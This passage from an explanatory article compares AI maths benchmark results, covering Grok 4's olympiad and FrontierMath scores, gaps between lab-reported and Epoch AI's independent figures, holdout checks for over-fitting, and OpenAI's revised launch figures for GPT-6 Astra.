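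Grok 4 scored 5 points out of 42, or 12%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 32%, o3 17% and o4-mini 14%. Of the models available at the time, only DeepSeek-R1 scored lower, at 7%. The contest has six problems, too few to make the small gaps to o3 and o4-mini reliable, but Gemini was well ahead. Grok 4 was the most expensive model in the test, at about $132 for each set of six proofs.

Many of Grok 4's attempts consisted of little more than a final answer, even though MathArena's prompt required a complete proof with every step explained. This may be a side effect of training that rewards correct final answers, but the test can't establish the cause.

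xAI then found that a short prompt it had used in training made Grok 4 write longer answers that looked more like proofs. MathArena ran the test again with this prompt, and Grok 4 scored 21%, as Epoch AI reports. That would put it ahead of o3 and o4-mini, but the comparison isn't like for like. xAI had picked a prompt that suited its model after seeing the first result, while the other models had only the standard one, and some of them might have improved with a tailored prompt too. The 12% is the fairer figure for ranking the models. The 21% is a better guide to what Grok 4 could do for someone who knew how to prompt it.

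Grok 4 solved none of the problems with either prompt and never scored more than 3 of the 7 points on a proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model in the original test to write a perfect proof, which it did in two of its four attempts at Problem 3.

This is hard to reconcile with the USAMO result. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the medium USAMO problem 30 on his difficulty scale for olympiad problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), five of the six IMO problems were rated 25 or lower, and Problem 1 was rated 5. Grok 4 averaged less than one point out of seven on Problem 1. Heavy may have been much better than Grok 4 was with 32 attempts. It could also have seen the USAMO solutions in training, since the contest took place in March, and xAI's graders may have been more lenient than MathArena's. Without an API for Heavy, outsiders could not easily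 find out which explanation was right.

The IMO scores also depend heavily on the setup. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, claimed that he got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems using only prompts and a scaffold. Epoch AI had not checked this in depth but found it plausible. If it is true, MathArena's 32% score for Gemini was far below what the model could do, and Grok 4's scores may have been too low as well.

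### Two mathematicians try Grok 4

Epoch AI also paid two research mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, to use the standard Grok 4 and describe how it performed. Both had a lot of experience with other models.

Naskręcki and Panova liked Grok 4's literature search best. Naskręcki asked how to compute the étale cohomology of curves, an advanced topic in algebraic geometry, and Grok 4 assembled the steps from published sources well enough to get a new researcher started. It also cited much more relevant literature than Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, and Naskręcki thought it might become a first choice for exploring a field. Panova found that it sometimes turned up obscure but correct references. On a problem from her own research, it found formulas that even experts might not know, then made a mistake in the final calculation.

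Grok 4's proofs were much weaker. Both mathematicians rated it comparable to other leading models but judged its proof-writing inadequate for research. Naskręcki found its reasoning "full of gaps" even after he asked for justification, which is consistent with the bare answers MathArena received. Panova, who works in algebraic combinatorics, found it especially weak in that field and too quick to try induction, even when it didn't suit the problem. On difficult questions, it searched in many directions without a clear strategy.

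A score can't show how a model fails, which matters a great deal to working mathematicians. Naskręcki reported that some of Grok 4's wrong proofs looked very convincing. Such proofs can seriously sidetrack a researcher, but FrontierMath doesn't catch them because it grades only final answers. People who use the model can also judge work that has no answer key, such as a reading list, and can notice when the model finds the right source but gets the arithmetic wrong. That kind of error is much easier to fix than a failure to understand the problem.

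This evidence is limited because it comes from two people who chose their own questions, knew which model they were using and did not keep a tally. Epoch was paying them for a study that xAI had commissioned, though their criticism of the proofs suggests that they did not feel obliged to be favorable. Their reports are good evidence that Grok 4 can do certain things, but weaker evidence of how often it does them or whether it outperforms rival models.

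Grok 4's results can also depend on whether people use the API or xAI's web app. Epoch AI asked several models how many trucks it takes to carry 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each in one trip, if each truck can carry 2,000 pounds. The answer is four, because each truck can carry only 26 whole stones, even though the total weight of 6,000 pounds equals the capacity of three trucks. Through the API, Grok 4 was right ten times out of ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro three times and o4-mini never. In the web app, Grok 4 got it wrong about half the time, and Epoch AI could not explain why.

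## FrontierMath scores measured by the labs and by Epoch

xAI published no FrontierMath score for Grok 4, but OpenAI has published several for its own models, and Epoch has tested most of the same models. For GPT-5, the two agree to within a point. For o3, OpenAI's first figure was about two and a half times Epoch's.

### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch's 10% for o3

OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on 20 December 2024. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every available model scored below 2% on FrontierMath, while o3 could get "over 25%" in "aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed OpenAI's figure but that Epoch could not vouch for it without running its own test on a holdout set, The Decoder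 reported. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch measured its score at about 10%.

BusinessGhana points out that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which Dataconomy describes as matching Epoch's 10%, so OpenAI had not hidden the weaker result. But Chen compared the higher figure with the other models' 2%, and those models presumably did not have the extra computation. It would have been fairer to claim a lead of about five times than one of more than twelve.

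Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's runs and could only suggest reasons for the gap. One is that OpenAI may have used the 180 problems in the November 2024 version of FrontierMath, whereas Epoch used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set still included all 180 and o3 failed the other 110, it would still score 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The different problem sets therefore can't explain the whole gap, and they probably explain little of it. Chance can't explain it either, because 15 points is about four standard errors.

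The 25% score also came from a version of o3 that OpenAI never released to the public. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The ARC Prize Foundation tested both versions on its own puzzles and found the released one significantly weaker, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports.

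Chen's statement shows that extra computation played a part, but not how OpenAI used it. A higher token limit might not have been enough. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score rose only from 25% to 29% when Epoch gave it ten times the usual limit. Many attempts at each problem could have made more difference. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, but 46% at least once in 32 runs. A developer can turn some of that gain into a higher score if it has a good way to choose among the answers, such as taking the most common one.

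The best evidence about the scaffold is a score OpenAI published in August 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gave o3 15.8% at high reasoning effort, with Python as the only tool. This was presumably the released model, which scored about 6 points lower in Epoch's test. If so, differences in setup could account for 6 points of the original 15-point gap, leaving about 9 for the different model and the extra computation. This estimate is rough because 6 points is only about two standard errors. OpenAI's scaffold was also not better for every model, since the same table gives o4-mini 15.4%, at the bottom of Epoch's range of 15–19%.

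### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

Eight days after Grok 4's release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and runs programs on a virtual computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports a score of 27.4% on Tiers 1–3, about twice Grok 4's. OpenAI ran the model 16 times on each problem and averaged the results. Epoch graded the answers, which makes the score stronger evidence than if OpenAI had graded them itself, although OpenAI still controlled the setup.

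ChatGPT agent had a browser, a terminal and 128,000 tokens per answer, while the older models it was compared with, o3 and o4-mini, were scored in Epoch's own runs with only Python and 100,000 tokens. Web access probably helped. ChatGPT agent solved 14 problems that no other model had solved in any run Epoch had collected. Epoch attributes this to search, since some FrontierMath problems require adapting obscure results.

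Dataconomy's *This is how ChatGPT becomes an agent that can take action* (2025) made the lead look much larger by giving the previous best score as 6.3%. That was o4-mini's score on Tier 4, which OpenAI had left out of this test. On Tiers 1–3, o4-mini had scored 15–19%.

OpenAI's and Epoch's scores were much closer for GPT-5, which came out in August. With high reasoning effort and Python, OpenAI measured 26.3% and Epoch 27%, a difference of about two problems.

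| Model | OpenAI's figure for Tiers 1–3 | Epoch's figure for Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 version | Over 25%; extra computation, number of attempts not given | Not tested |
| o3, released version | 15.8%; Python, number of attempts not given | About 10%; Python, one run |
| o4-mini | 15.4%; Python, number of attempts not given | 15–19%; Python |
| ChatGPT agent | 27.4%; browser and terminal, average of 16 attempts | Graded OpenAI's attempts |
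| GPT-5, high effort | 26.3%; Python, number of attempts not given | 27%; Python, one run |

Runbear's *GPT-5 benchmarks* also lists a score of 32.1% with Python for GPT-5 Pro, a version of GPT-5 that uses longer reasoning. Runbear is a software vendor, and its blog is a weak source for the score.

Users may not get these results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) says the company tested at high reasoning effort, which is "the upper bound of what a user might experience".

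### Three stronger systems on Tier 4

Later in 2025, Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy on Tier 4. None of them had an API at the time, so Epoch entered the problems into the web apps with a simple prompt and graded the answers by hand. All three could search the web and run code. Epoch considers search fair on FrontierMath because the problems are not online and mathematicians also look up papers.

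GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) and Deep Think five (10%), a difference that is not statistically significant. Epoch wrote that Grok 4 Heavy "lags" but did not give its score in the text. If Heavy solved at least one problem, its gap to GPT-5 Pro could also be due to chance. Even if it solved only one, two equally good models with seven correct answers between them would split them that unevenly about 11% of the time.

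Grok 4 Heavy led xAI's self-graded USAMO chart but did not lead on Tier 4. These Tier 4 scores are not directly comparable with standard Grok 4's 2%, because that run had no web search and lost eight problems to API errors. After GPT-5 Pro became available through an API, Epoch reran it on the usual scaffold without search. It again solved six problems, which suggests that search made little difference to its total.

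Search can still change what a particular problem tests. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve one of the Tier 4 problems, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. According to Epoch AI, the problem's author had not known about the preprint.

### Does OpenAI's access inflate its scores?

Critics worry that OpenAI's models do better on FrontierMath than they would on fresh problems, because the company has most of the solutions. Epoch can check for this with the holdout set, which contains 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems.

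Across its two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once. Five were in the holdout set (25% of that set), and three were among the 28 problems that OpenAI has (11%). If access had inflated the score, one would expect a higher rate on the problems OpenAI has.

But eight problems can't settle much. If access made no difference and both groups were equally hard, about 3.3 of the eight would be holdout problems on average, and five or more would be about 18% of the time. To see how large an effect is still possible, let R be the solve rate on the problems OpenAI has, divided by the solve rate on the holdout problems. The expected share of solved problems that come from the holdout set is then

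20 / (20 + 28R).

The observed share is 5/8, with an exact 95% interval of 24% to 91%. This puts R between about 0.07 and 2.2. Access could therefore have doubled GPT-5 Pro's solve rate, but a doubling is barely consistent with the data, and a 50% increase would fit better.

GPT-5.2 Pro, a newer model, solved 10 of the 20 holdout problems but only 5 of the other 28, and Epoch AI concluded in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". If the two groups were equally hard, there would be only about a 2% chance that at least 10 of the 15 solved problems came from the holdout set. Having the solutions to the other 28 should not make a model worse at them, so the holdout problems are probably easier for these models. That weakens the check for over-fitting, because easier holdout problems could hide a real advantage on the others. A better test would be to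 compare the scores on each group of models from Google or Anthropic, which have neither group.

On Tiers 1–3, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a larger share of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has (52%) than of the holdout problems (42%). Epoch AI notes that this difference is not statistically significant. With only 53 holdout problems, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, so the true difference could be from −5 to 25 points. OpenAI also has the statements of these holdout problems, so the comparison tests only whether having the solutions helps.

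There is no good evidence that access inflated OpenAI's scores. A very large effect on Tier 4 looks unlikely, but a moderate effect on Tiers 1–3, where Grok 4 got its main score, remains possible.

### Why honest evaluators disagree

In a review of how evaluators run benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the scaffold matters most when a model has to work through many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. A scaffold tailored to one model may show that model's best performance, but it makes comparisons with other models less fair. Epoch uses one scaffold for all models on FrontierMath, so its scores are better for ranking models than for finding their limits.

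The way an evaluator accesses a model also affects its score. OpenAI reports improvements of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found a gap of 23 percentage points between two APIs on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks. Some companies that host open models cut answers short or allow fewer tokens than they advertise. In one case, Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting, so a model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

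Hosting companies tend to have more trouble with new models, which evaluators are in a hurry to test. Grok 4's timeouts fit this pattern. Epoch AI had similar problems with DeepSeek-V3.2, which it ran through an outside host to protect the FrontierMath problems. Epoch eventually used a random sample of 100 problems and retried each one until the request went through.

Evaluators also make mistakes. Epoch meant to do its 32 runs of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but a bug in its system set the effort to medium.

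Scoring is another source of disagreement. Some benchmarks use a second language model to judge answers, and the choice of judge can noticeably change the result. FrontierMath avoids this by grading automatically, but its problems can change. GPT-5 scored 22% on the corrected Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. The stronger GPT-5 Pro scored lower than that on the old version.

Developers' scores match independent results on some other tests. Epoch AI found this on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, even though evaluators use different prompts and settings. When Epoch varied these for one model, its scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on such a small test. GPQA Diamond is simple to run because the model chooses from four options and needs no tools. Outsiders also reproduced xAI's no-tools scores on short-answer mathematics contests. FrontierMath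 involves code, long reasoning and a token budget, so larger gaps are to be expected.

Many launch figures have no rival's score to compare with. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from 2025 by 11 developers, including xAI and OpenAI. Of the 231 benchmarks they highlighted, 63.2% were used by only one developer and 38.5% appeared in only one release. GPQA Diamond was among the few in wide use.

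### The changing figures for GPT-6 Astra

The scores a lab publishes can change, as they did when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI published the announcement shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it and put it back up almost two hours later with different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. The last column gives the figures in OpenAI's post as of 5 September.

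| Benchmark | Model | First figure | Changed to | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | No change | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| OpenAI's internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's internal hallucination test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
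| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), cybersecurity | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding | GPT-6 Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

Each problem on the corrected Tier 4 is worth 2.4 points, so the drop from 87.8% to 78% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 equals four problems and doubles Astra's lead from four problems to eight. Forlini reports that the figure for Fable 5.1 was 83% on the evening of 4 September. Either OpenAI changed it again by the next day, or Forlini confused it with the score of OpenAI's previous model, Sol, which was also 83%.

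An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that the company had made fixes to give its best estimates. Not every change favoured OpenAI, since Anthropic's scores on HealthBench Professional went up. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were suspicious, saying that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to help its marketing. They also complained that OpenAI's technical documentation did not even give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

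OpenAI also states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". Reporting the highest of several noisy scores biases the result upward. If four effort levels were equally good and each score typically varied by 3 points from run to run, the highest would be about 3 points too high on average. Epoch reported both of Grok 4's scores on Tiers 1–3. A company following OpenAI's rule would have reported only the higher one, 14%.

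The scaffold made a far bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. According to Forlini, the ARC Prize Foundation measured 99.9% for Astra with a powerful scaffold and 63% with the benchmark's standard one. OpenAI's post lists the 99.9%, with a footnote about the scaffold. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores shifted so close to a launch, but he wants companies to explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a figure.
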